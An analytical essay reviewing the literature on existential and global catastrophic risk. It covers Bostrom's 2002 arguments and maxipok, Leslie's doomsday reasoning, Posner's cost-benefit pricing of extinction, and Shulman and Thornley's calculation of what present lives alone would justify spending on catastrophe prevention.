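Bostrom argued that we can't manage existential risks by trial and error. After extinction, nobody is left to learn anything, and after a permanent loss of potential, survivors may understand the mistake but can't correct it. People can learn from recoverable catastrophes and correct their mistakes, so this argument separates them from existential risks fairly well. Still, we can learn something about the worst disasters from milder ones. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that small meteor impacts help us estimate how often large ones happen. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods also question the idea that we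 would get only one chance, because it assumes that a dangerous technology arrives fully formed overnight.

Bostrom's second reason was that neither evolution nor culture has prepared us for existential risks. People have long experience of poisonous foods, earthquakes, world wars and epidemics, but no experience of human extinction. This argument depends on how new a danger is rather than how permanent its effects would be. A nuclear winter would be equally unfamiliar whether humanity recovered or went extinct, while an epidemic is a familiar kind of danger even if it kills everyone.

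Safety from existential disasters is also a global public good: everyone benefits from it, including those who don't pay. A country with 1 per cent of the world's people that considers only its own citizens will pay for a safety measure only if the worldwide benefit is at least a hundred times the cost. This is a strong argument for international action, but it applies equally to the thinning of the ozone layer, which Bostrom gives as an example of an endurable risk.

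Bostrom's final reason is that the harm from an existential disaster is many times greater if we count future generations. He made this point in one sentence and added that the factor depends on how much we discount future benefits. He didn't discuss person-affecting views at this point. Of his reasons, this one most clearly separates existential disasters from recoverable ones, because most future lives would still be lived if humanity recovered from a catastrophe.

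The lack of preparation and the need for cooperation therefore support treating global catastrophes as one broad class. The case for a narrower class of existential risks depends on the loss being permanent and the future being valuable.

Cremer and Kemp object that we don't understand human societies and the Earth system well enough to sort catastrophes into existential and recoverable ones. Bostrom could answer that he needs only probabilities. Suppose a pandemic kills 4 billion people, with a 2 per cent chance that civilization never recovers and no later generations live. If recovery would have led to another 80 billion lives, the expected loss of future lives is 1.6 billion. With Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future lives, it is 10 trillion. We can compare these losses without deciding which class the pandemic belongs to. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend something similar, asking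 how much a given process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction.

Bostrom also thought the subject neglected, and complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks. In 2013 he supported a similar remark with a search of the database Scopus, which found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide. JSTOR, a database mainly for the humanities and social sciences, gave 66,809 results for "human extinction", though many of those probably contain the two words without being about the subject. Their wider point is still fair, because a search for one phrase misses most research on nuclear war or pandemics. In 2002 Bostrom could fairly say only that little work considered these dangers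 together.

### "Lower than 25%"

Bostrom described two ways to estimate our chances of avoiding existential disaster. The direct way is to list everything that could go wrong, give each item a probability, and subtract the total from one. This is exact only if no two of the disasters could both happen. If there were ten independent dangers of 3 per cent each, the total would be 30 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 26 per cent. Bostrom ranked his scenarios but didn't assign them probabilities, so readers can't calculate the total from his list.

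The indirect way to estimate existential risk is to draw conclusions from general features of the world, without guessing how particular technologies will develop. Bostrom's best-known example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we have seen no signs of extraterrestrial life. If civilizations often arose and spread through space, we might expect to have noticed. Some step between a lifeless planet and a visible civilization must therefore be extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson called that step the Great Filter. If it isn't in our past, it is in our future, perhaps because most civilizations destroy themselves once they have the technology to do so.

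Bostrom thought that the filter could well be in the past. The first self-replicating molecules might have been a very unlikely accident, and so might the first complex cells. He concluded that we can't learn much from the argument at present, but that we could if we found traces of independent life on another planet, above all many-celled life. He called such a discovery bad news, because the early steps would then look easier and the filter would more probably lie ahead.

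Bostrom also discussed observation selection effects, which arise when we could not have observed certain outcomes. Because of these effects, our species' long survival is weaker evidence than it seems that natural disasters rarely wipe out species like ours. Even if such disasters sterilized nearly every planet like the Earth, anyone asking how common they are would live on one of the exceptions. This doesn't show that the danger is high.

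Bostrom also drew on an argument he had made elsewhere, that people who don't believe they live in a simulation must accept either that we will almost certainly never become posthuman or that almost no posthuman civilization contains people who run many simulations of their ancestors. He also suspected that films and novels make us underestimate the risk of dull endings, because a story in which humanity suddenly dies out isn't very entertaining. But he admitted that the evidence on how people misjudge risks was mixed.

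Bostrom then gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. None of the arguments produces this number. By his own account, we can learn little from the Fermi paradox, and selection effects and biased intuitions are mainly reasons to distrust optimism.

He also gave no time period, although Cremer and Kemp report the figure as an estimate for the coming century. If the hazard is constant, a 25 per cent risk over a century means about 0.29 per cent a year, 29 times Ng's estimate of the extinction hazard. At Ng's rate of 0.01 per cent a year, the risk would reach 25 per cent after about 2,900 years. Bostrom and Ng may not have disagreed much, especially since Bostrom's figure also includes crunches, shrieks and whimpers.

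Beard (2020), a review of methods for estimating such probabilities, found that researchers often rely on figures from poor versions of the available methods when better ones exist. The book version, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, opens with a remark by Sagan that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims. Bostrom's figure doesn't meet that standard, but he didn't present it as a measurement. His argument for studying the subject doesn't depend on the figure either, since he wrote that even a probability of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention.

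### What Bostrom took from Leslie

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie had already surveyed the ways humanity might die out. Bostrom called the book excellent and cited it for the size of the world's plutonium stocks and the history of mass extinctions. He referred readers to its first two chapters for more detail on several of the bangs, and to its fourth for the ethics of human extinction. Leslie also commented on Bostrom's paper. Bostrom's grid, his four classes and his inclusion of disasters that people survive don't come from the parts of the book he cites.

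Leslie's own estimate varied. In *The end is nigh*, an article published the same year as the book, Leslie (1996) wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent and then raised it to 40 per cent. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, quotes him as putting the chance of survival over the same period at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies a risk of 30 per cent.

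He raised his estimate because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter first proposed. Leslie (1999) wrote in *Risking human extinction* that about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity ends soon, our place in its history is fairly ordinary. If it survives and fills the galaxy, we are among the very first people, which would be surprising. Leslie took this as evidence that humanity will end soon.

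*Apocalypse not just now*, a review essay on the doomsday argument in the London Review of Books, calls the two hypotheses Doom Soon and Doom Delayed. Suppose Doom Soon has a probability of 5 per cent, and ten times as many people will ever live if doom is delayed. If each of us is like a random draw from everyone who ever lives, finding ourselves this early is ten times as likely under Doom Soon, and its probability rises to 34 per cent. If a thousand times as many people would live, it rises to 98 per cent. Leslie's change from 5 to 40 per cent corresponds to a factor of only about 13. A long future could easily contain thousands of times as many people as a short one, so he must have applied the argument at much less than full strength.

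Bostrom discussed the doomsday argument but didn't rely on it. He thought it might be sound in theory but that our situation doesn't meet some of its conditions. The similarity between Leslie's 30 per cent and Bostrom's 25 per cent is weak support for either figure, because the two rest partly on different grounds and Leslie's covers only extinction within five centuries.

### Maxipok

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He argued that such a disaster would be so bad that reducing its probability should be a dominant consideration whenever we act for the good of humanity as a whole.

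The name maxipok resembles maximin, the rule that we should choose the action with the best worst case. But maximin has absurd implications when extinction is possible. Some disaster could kill everyone whatever we do, so every action's worst case includes extinction, and these worst cases differ only in how pleasant life is before then. Bostrom concluded that maximin implies we should start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

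The following example, which isn't Bostrom's, shows the difference. Humanity can either pay for safety or spend the money on enjoying itself.

| | Chance of disaster | Value if disaster comes | Value otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for safety | 10% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Enjoy the money | 20% | 10 | 1,010 |

Maximin favours enjoying the money, because the worst outcome is then worth 10 instead of 5. Maxipok favours safety, because it raises the chance of an okay outcome from 80 to 90 per cent. Expected value also favours safety, by about 900 to 810.

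Maxipok and expected value can rank policies differently when some okay outcomes are much better than others. Suppose one policy gives a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 1,000, another gives an 89.9 per cent chance of a future worth 1,100, and a disaster is worth nothing. Maxipok ranks the first policy higher, but the second has the higher expected value, about 989 compared with 900. Similarly, in Ng's model, a small but permanent gain in welfare could justify a small risk of extinction. Bostrom acknowledged other moral goals and said that the rule was not absolute.

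Bostrom hoped that maxipok would help people set priorities. He worried that much moral effort goes into "feel-good projects", because preventing a disaster that hasn't happened brings little satisfaction or praise. In a footnote he guessed that a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on existential risks but almost none to world peace. That may have been true of research in 2002. But peace between nuclear powers is also a way to avoid existential disaster, so using maxipok to choose between funding research and funding peace requires an estimate of what a million dollars would achieve in each.

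### Whose potential?

The most common criticism concerns the word "potential". In the original version of their study, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that Bostrom's work belongs to a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism (the view that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living), total utilitarianism, and a strong form of the claim that our effects on the distant future matter most. They objected that, under this approach, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress counts as an existential disaster, as does a nuclear war that soon kills everyone.

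Schuster and Woods make a similar complaint about maxipok. They argue that a future in which people remain human sounds okay, but Bostrom's definition rules it out, which makes a posthuman future an obligation. They find it astonishing that anyone could regard remaining human as a kind of existential threat.

The definition sets a minimum loss, and some disasters may far exceed it, so both futures can be existential disasters without being equally bad. The objection is stronger against maxipok, because someone who only maximizes the probability of an okay outcome has no reason to prefer the sustainable billion years to extinction.

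The sustainable future looks like a drastic loss only when compared with something much larger, such as Bostrom's later estimate of 10³⁸ simulated minds per century across our part of the universe. If 5 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, about 50 quadrillion people would live over a billion years. That is a hundred times Sagan's figure, and he would surely have welcomed such a future.

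Bostrom's own grid offers a less controversial standard, by which a disaster is terminal if it stops the victims from living the kind of life *they* aspire to. In his classification, he replaced their aspirations with posthumanity. If everyone freely chose to keep today's technology, nobody would suffer a terminal loss by the first standard, but humanity would suffer a crunch by the second. Bostrom could reply that later generations may want something else, and that a permanent end to progress takes the choice away from them. This is a better argument for his view than the claim that posthuman life is superior, and it also explains why permanence matters, since a pause of a century would leave the choice open.

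Ord later took a similar approach. He defined humanity's potential as all the futures open to it, and proposed that we first make ourselves safe and then spend a long time deciding which future we want. Cremer and Kemp answer that we can't know which risks to reduce until we know which futures are worth protecting. They accept that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid could destroy many futures that different people value. Beyond extinction and a few obvious dystopias, though, people disagree about which futures to protect. Transhumanists, for example, see slower technological progress as a danger, while others see it as a precaution.

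Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the probability of extinction and of global catastrophes separately from the question of which societies are worth having. This would prevent the common mistake of reporting Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe as the risk of extinction. But a permanent regime that enslaved nearly everyone would not be an extinction and might not cause mass death, so researchers would need some view about good and bad societies to recognise it as one of the worst disasters. Cremer and Kemp concede that Bostrom stated his values openly, which makes them easy for readers to reject.

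Schuster and Woods also criticize the category for what it leaves out. They think Bostrom was callous to call the worst catastrophes in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" and to classify genocide as merely local. They argue that those who commit genocide want to permanently change what it is to be human, which sounds like an existential risk by Bostrom's own definition. Bostrom did describe genocide as terminal for its victims, and he listed a permanent, repressive world regime among the existential risks he called "shrieks". But he did not give the argument needed to support his claim that past catastrophes have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness.

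### Preemptive force

Bostrom thought that states should be ready, as a last resort, to act alone and, if necessary, to attack first. In his example, a leading laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything, atom by atom. The machine can make destructive robots much more easily than defences against them, and other laboratories will soon have similar machines. Most countries agree to limit and monitor the technology until defences are ready, but a few refuse. Bostrom argued that if persuasion and pressure fail, the countries that agreed must use or threaten force. He wrote that a country's "mere decision to go forward" without enough regulation must count as an act of aggression.

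Bostrom set limits on when and how a state may attack another to prevent an existential catastrophe. Inaction must be highly likely to lead to the catastrophe, the attackers must use no more force than they need, and they might owe compensation to the people of the country they attack. His conclusion is hard to resist in his example because he stipulated that without action someone will sooner or later destroy the biosphere. Many people who don't care about posthumanity, or even about future generations, would agree that a state may use force to save everyone now alive.

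Real governments would not have that certainty. Schell had warned twenty years earlier that they might excuse terrible abuses by claiming to defend the species. Bostrom's theory of risk makes the problem worse because, under it, people should act on their best current estimate even if the danger later turns out to have been impossible. A country that sincerely thought the first atomic test was likely to ignite the atmosphere could have justified an attack to stop it.

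Cremer and Kemp think that such recommendations, based on speculative thought experiments, could help to create the dystopias that researchers fear. They note that in 2019 Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance as a protection against dangerous inventions, and that because of the nuclear threat, the American president can already order a nuclear attack alone. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after the researchers allowed for the disasters' size and severity. The powers may not have caused these deaths, since governments that manage a disaster badly might also be quicker to use them. Cremer and Kemp would put drastic measures before assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would bear the risk.

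Schuster and Woods add that several states might act at once, each citing a different emergency. This is a problem on Bostrom's own terms, because an attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, the second disaster on his list. Suppose a strike lowers the risk from a new technology from 5 to 2 per cent but adds a 4 per cent risk of a nuclear war that ends civilization for good. The strike would violate maxipok, because it would raise the total risk from 5 to about 6 per cent.

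## Posner (2004) and the Oxford volume (2008): costing catastrophe and defining the term

Under maxipok, we should make existential disaster less likely, but the principle doesn't specify how much a government should spend to do so. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago who had helped to found the economic study of law, addressed this question in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He treated extinction as a cost like any other, assigning it a dollar value and multiplying that by its probability.

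The method is easiest to follow for a disaster that most people survive. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) imagined a tsunami like the Indian Ocean one striking once a century and killing 250,000 people, an average of 2,500 a year. Sirens, emergency broadcasts and lessons in spotting the warning signs would save many lives for a moderate sum, so they are worth buying. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more, but in most places the yearly cost would be too high compared with the yearly expected loss.

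We cannot use experience to estimate the frequency of extinction or put a price on it. In *The Big One*, a long review written for economists, Parson (2007) explains how Posner chose which catastrophes to study. Posner looked for hazards that at worst could end advanced civilization, humanity or all life on Earth. He set aside volcanoes and natural pandemics as too small. He also set aside self-copying nanomachines and hostile superintelligent machines, which he thought were decades away, although nanotechnology had headed Bostrom's list two years earlier. That left asteroids, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism.

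### The particle accelerator

In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island started a collider that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that the collisions might produce a "strangelet", a particle containing an unusual kind of quark. If it were stable and negatively charged, it would attract ordinary nuclei, convert some of their matter and grow. The reaction might continue until it had turned the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. Most physicists thought each of these conditions highly unlikely.

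Posner weighed this risk against the benefits of the research. Parson reports these figures:

1. The accident would kill 6 billion people. Posner doubled this to 12 billion to allow for future lives that nobody would live. At $50,000 a life, extinction costs $600 trillion.
2. He put the probability at 1 in 10 million a year, a value between the estimates of two teams of physicists.
3. The expected cost is therefore $60 million a year.
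4. Over the collider's ten working years, discounted at 3 per cent a year, this adds up to about $500 million.
5. Without the risk, the collider is worth about $400 million. It yields $250 million a year, or about $2.1 billion in present value, and costs $1.7 billion.
6. With the risk, it is worth about minus $100 million, so nobody should run it.

Posner counted future people only by doubling the number of lives in the first step, which added 6 billion, whereas Sagan had counted 500 trillion. Even that small addition decides the result in this example. Without it, the expected cost falls to about $250 million and the collider has a net benefit of about $150 million.

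This happens only because Posner assigned such a low dollar value to a life. Elsewhere in the book he used $2 million. At that value, the 6 billion people now alive are worth $12 quadrillion, and the expected loss is $1.2 billion a year, nearly five times the collider's yearly benefit. So anyone who accepts Posner's probability and an ordinary value for a life can reject the collider without giving any weight to future people.

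The probability is much harder to accept. Parson shows that if we use the European team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million a year, the expected cost over ten years falls to $10 million, and the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test. The smallest of the Brookhaven limits reduces the cost to $10,000. The estimate of the benefits is no more certain. If they are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider fails the test even if it is perfectly safe.

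Reviewers disagreed about what Posner's figure of 1 in 10 million meant. Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, takes it to cover the whole decade. The expected toll is then 60 deaths a year instead of 600, and the expected cost is about $50 million, which is too little to justify stopping the project.

Hemel also asked several Harvard physicists about the danger, and all dismissed it. One pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, often with more energy than the collider can produce. Posner had anticipated this argument, writing that a cosmic ray hitting a stationary target scatters the nuclei, so they are less likely to clump together than after a head-on collision. The laboratory's safety study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relied in the end on "compelling physics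 arguments", which its authors believed ruled out a dangerous event beyond any reasonable level of concern.

Reassurance of this kind is hard to use in a cost-benefit analysis. If a catastrophe is priced at $600 trillion, even a risk of 1 in 600 million a year has an expected cost of $1 million a year, so we would need to know whether "beyond reasonable concern" means one in a billion or one in a trillion. Physicists can't measure that difference. Parson doubts that calculation could settle the matter anyway. The only evident way to remove the risk is to stop the research, and people who disagree about stopping it mostly disagree about whether caution matters more than knowledge.

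Posner himself was less strict in a talk on the subject. According to Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he said that a one-in-many-million chance of destroying the world did not justify cutting off federal money for this branch of physics.

### A lower price for rarer deaths

Economists estimate the value of a life from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is also the median value for American workers in a survey by the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy. Posner used the survey but adopted lower values, partly because people in poor countries can't pay as much.

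The drop to $50,000 has another cause, Posner's proposal to cut the value of a life by as much as a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million, because people tend to ignore such small risks. The philosopher Peter Singer called the proposal "bizarre" in a review. Hemel finds the idea intuitive, since at some point nobody will pay more for a slightly better seat belt.

Parson's objection seems decisive. Even when the value of life is constant, people pay less to avoid a smaller risk. At $5 million a life, escaping a one-in-a-million risk is worth $5, and escaping a one-in-a-billion risk is worth half a cent. Posner's proposal reduces the payment a second time. People also often exaggerate tiny risks that they find unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreadful, and extinction by strangelet is surely all three.

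The lower price also produces a strange result when we compare two of Posner's asteroids. One is ten kilometres wide and kills everyone, at a cost of $600 trillion. The other is two kilometres wide and kills 1.5 billion people. It strikes more often than once in a million years, so he valued these lives at $2 million each, or $3 quadrillion in total. Killing a quarter of humanity therefore costs five times as much as killing all of it, the reverse of what Schell, Sagan and Parfit had argued. Posner can hardly have intended this. It happens because he let the probability of a disaster affect the size of the loss, when he should have kept the two separate until the last step.

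Posner used the asteroid figures for what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. This method divides what society spends on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost, instead of starting with an estimate of its probability. The result is the probability at which the spending would make sense. The world was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids. Dividing that by the $3 quadrillion cost of a two-kilometre impact gives a chance of about 1 in 750 million a year. The actual chance was about 1 in 250,000, some 3,000 times as high, so he concluded that we should spend more.

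Parson points out that this shortcut leaves out how well the money works. Let *E* be the spending, *L* the loss and *P* the probability of disaster, and suppose that spending reduces the probability according to *P* = *kE*^(−*a*). The total cost is *E* + *PL*, which is lowest when

*E*/*L* = *aP*

Posner's rule is right only if *a* is 1. If nothing can reduce the risk, *a* is zero and we should spend nothing, however terrible the disaster. If a small sum can remove the risk entirely, we should spend no more than that. A gap of 3,000 is so large that most of these doubts don't change the conclusion about asteroids, which Parson accepts. For climate change, Posner's figures left out about $3 billion of American spending on technology. Once Parson corrected this and allowed for some delay before the catastrophe, current spending looked somewhere between roughly right and ten times too low.

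Other critics rejected putting any price on humanity. A writer for Mises Daily called the $600 trillion figure perhaps the greatest unintentional *reductio ad absurdum* of this school of economics. But any government that spends a limited amount on asteroid defense implicitly limits the value it places on survival, and it may as well examine that value. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) likewise concluded in *Policymaking for posterity* that even extinction does not deserve an infinite negative value.

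Martin Weitzman raised a more technical problem with cost-benefit analysis, which works best when we know the probabilities and when extreme outcomes are very rare. He argued that when a catastrophe's tiny probability is itself highly uncertain, the uncertainty gives extreme outcomes much more weight. Posner's single figure of 1 in 10 million leaves out this uncertainty.

### Matheny's price for a year of life

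Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact. His estimate was about $2.50, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, an organization he advised.

The figure is easy to reproduce. If a defence system costs $20 billion and lasts a century, and an impact of this size happens once in 100 million years, the chance of an impact during the system's lifetime is one in a million. Matheny assumed that the defence would work half the time, as AI Impacts notes, so it lowers the risk by 1 in 2 million. If 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, extinction would destroy 16 quadrillion years of life. The system therefore saves an expected 8 billion years of life, at $2.50 each.

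If we count only the 10 billion people alive at the time of the impact, and assume each would otherwise live another 40 years, the system saves 200,000 years of life at $100,000 each. Counting the long future makes the defence 40,000 times as cost-effective, while Posner's allowance for future lives only doubles its cost-effectiveness. Yet $100,000 is not an outlandish price for a year of life in a rich country, so the benefit to the present generation alone might almost justify the expense.

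Matheny made a stronger claim, quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), that even if humanity were going to die out within a generation, ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. This seems much too high for extinction-level impacts alone. If one such impact kills 6 billion people every 50 to 100 million years, the average is 60 to 120 deaths a year. At $7 million a life, preventing them all would be worth less than $1 billion a year.

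The smaller impacts make up the difference. By Posner's figures, two-kilometre asteroids kill an average of 6,000 people a year, a loss of $42 billion at the same value per life. So for someone who cares only about people now alive, the main reason to look for asteroids is the danger from those too small to kill most of us. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, which builds on Matheny's work, sorts asteroids by diameter, the best single guide to how much damage they would do. AI Impacts cites an estimate of $250 million a year for a search and a deflection test, which is small by either calculation.

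Counting all future lives can produce absurd sums. RealClearScience reports a calculation by the writer Bryan Walsh, who valued every present and future life at $50,000. At that value, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, and it would make sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on asteroids, more than nine times the output of the world economy. The two totals imply a 1 in 200,000 chance of an extinction-level impact each year. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, the justified spending would be $1.5 trillion a year, still 6,000 times the cost of the search.

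### What present lives alone would justify

Seth Baum argued in 2015 that we can justify action against catastrophe without appealing to the far future. He reasoned that many people care little about the distant future but can support the same measures for their nearer-term benefits. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agree with Baum and give a calculation for the United States.

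Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future generations proves too much. If losing those generations would be overwhelmingly bad, governments should accept extreme sacrifices now for a tiny reduction in the risk. They might have to cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists not to develop new technologies, and build colonies underground. Voters would not accept this, and Shulman and Thornley also see moral objections to imposing it on them.

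Their own case begins with the risk to an average American. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their estimates for the next hundred years, taken largely from Toby Ord, are 10 per cent for artificial intelligence, 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. At least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe, so each American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

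Shulman and Thornley then propose a programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. To be cautious, they suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

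About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The table applies the same 80 per cent to the less cautious assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable.

| Reduction in risk | Value of a life | Yearly discount rate | Total benefit | Benefit to Americans now alive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
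| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $517 billion |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $6.4 trillion |

If these reductions are achievable, present lives alone would therefore justify one country spending between $50 billion and $640 billion a year. Counting foreigners, future generations and catastrophes with fewer than 5 billion deaths by the same standard would raise that figure. For comparison, Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biological security at about $3 billion in 2019, and spending on the catastrophic risks of AI at less than $100 million a year.

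The least well supported number is the risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence. They think the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This mostly explains what the claim means and gives little evidence that it is true. Nobody has measured how much any of these interventions would achieve, though removing about a twentieth of the risk seems modest.

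Nearly 94 per cent of the itemized cost, about $300 billion, is for preventing pandemics, but more than half of the estimated risk comes from AI. The $20 billion for AI safety and nuclear diplomacy would pay for itself in benefits to living Americans if it lowered the risk by just 0.004 percentage points. The pandemic measures would have to lower it by 0.058 points, about a fifth of the whole risk from engineered pandemics if that risk is 3 per cent per century.

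Shulman and Thornley make a good case for the expensive part, the pandemic measures. Economists have put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics of that size seem to happen about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate for an event that has never happened, or on the idea that global catastrophes are special.

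The case for some measures does depend on future people. By the ordinary count, the survivors' shelter from the discussion of Parfit saves hardly anyone. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund such measures to the extent that citizens want them for moral reasons. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the annual budget would be $1.65 billion. They expect this approach to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to the far future, because the best measures would be funded first and each later one would reduce the risk by less.

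They also criticize Matheny for mixing the two kinds of argument. It would be misleading to calculate a price of $2.50 for a year of life by counting a million years of future lives, and then call it a bargain because hospitals pay $50,000. The hospitals' threshold doesn't count people who might never exist. If governments funded everything that passed such a test, their citizens would pay far more than they had agreed to.

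### The Oxford volume and its threshold

Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths is one of the highest in use. A much lower one appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković 2008), a collection published four years after Posner's book that did more than any other to establish the name of the subject. The plan for the collection dates from a 2004 visit to Oxford by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer from Belgrade.

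The book brings together specialists who would rarely have read each other. It opens with background chapters, including ones on biased judgement, insurance and Posner's approach to public policy, and then groups the hazards by whether they arise from nature, unintended consequences or hostile acts. It covers supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, which Posner had thought too small. In the foreword, the astronomer Martin Rees used the reasoning behind buying insurance, multiplying probability by consequences, to argue that some of these dangers deserve more attention than they get.

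The publisher's catalogue description defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". In the introduction, the editors deliberately left the boundary vague between two markers. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a large earthquake, is too small to count. One that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage counts, even if it spares some part of the world.

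This threshold includes many events that have already happened. Both world wars killed more than 10 million people, and so did the 1918 influenza. Covid-19 qualifies on its cost to the United States alone, estimated at $16 trillion. Researchers can therefore learn from past cases, whereas there are none for events that kill 5 billion people. But 10 million people were about 0.15 per cent of the world's population in 2008, and nothing in Parfit's or Sagan's argument applies especially to a loss of that size.

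Bostrom and Ćirković also expanded the grid from Bostrom's 2002 paper. They added a level of intensity for harm too slight to notice, and a level of scope, "trans-generational", for harm that affects later generations as well as people now alive. Human extinction is both trans-generational and terminal. Existential risks became an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks, which also include disasters humanity would survive.

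Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written several critical studies of existential risk, objected that the enlarged scale of scope mixes space with time. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how widely a harm spreads, but "trans-generational" describes how long it lasts. A harmful mutation can stay within one family for generations, while a worldwide influenza spreads widely but ends sooner, so a single scale can't represent both spread and duration. Separating the two would solve this but would require a three-dimensional diagram.

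The problem matters because the case for treating existential risk separately depends mostly on duration. On the enlarged grid, a disaster that lasts three generations and one that lasts forever can fall in the same place, though by Sagan's arithmetic they could differ by a factor of many thousands. In 2013 Bostrom added another level, "pan-generational", for harm to all or nearly all future generations. This separates lasting harm from permanent harm, but it still puts space and time on one scale.

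### From potential to percentages

In the same 2013 paper, Bostrom revised his definition of an existential risk, which now had to threaten either the "premature extinction" of the intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic, permanent loss of its potential for "desirable future development". He added "premature" to allow for an end that comes after humanity has had its time. Adding "desirable" makes plain that we must decide which futures are good before we can say which disasters are existential. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about Bostrom's values applies to this version too, but the definition now makes those values visible.

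Bostrom also replaced his earlier categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He now measured success by reaching "technological maturity", roughly the fullest possible control over nature, instead of by becoming posthuman. A society of ordinary human beings could in principle reach it, but a society that chose to stop well short would still count as stagnant.

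By contrast, the 2016 report on global catastrophic risks from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization, set a threshold: the death of about 10 per cent of the world's population, or comparable damage. In 2016 that meant some 750 million people, 75 times the larger marker in the Oxford volume. A percentage keeps its meaning as the population grows, and forecasters can answer questions about it. Shulman and Thornley report that forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated a 33 per cent chance that the population would fall by at least 10 per cent within a five-year period before 2100.

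Such estimates depend heavily on the threshold chosen. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100, but only a 2 per cent chance that one would cause human extinction. Ord puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war over the next century at 5 per cent and the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent, so an estimate of "the risk of catastrophe from nuclear war" could vary by a factor of 50 depending on how catastrophe is defined.

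Shulman and Thornley's own total shows how easily this happens. They use Ord's estimates of existential risk from AI and pandemics as the risk of events that kill at least 5 billion people. If machines permanently took control but left most people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet their definition. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would always kill 5 billion people, although researchers disagree widely about nuclear winter. But they leave out pandemics that kill 5 billion people without permanently ending civilization, so the errors partly cancel.

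### The definition in American law

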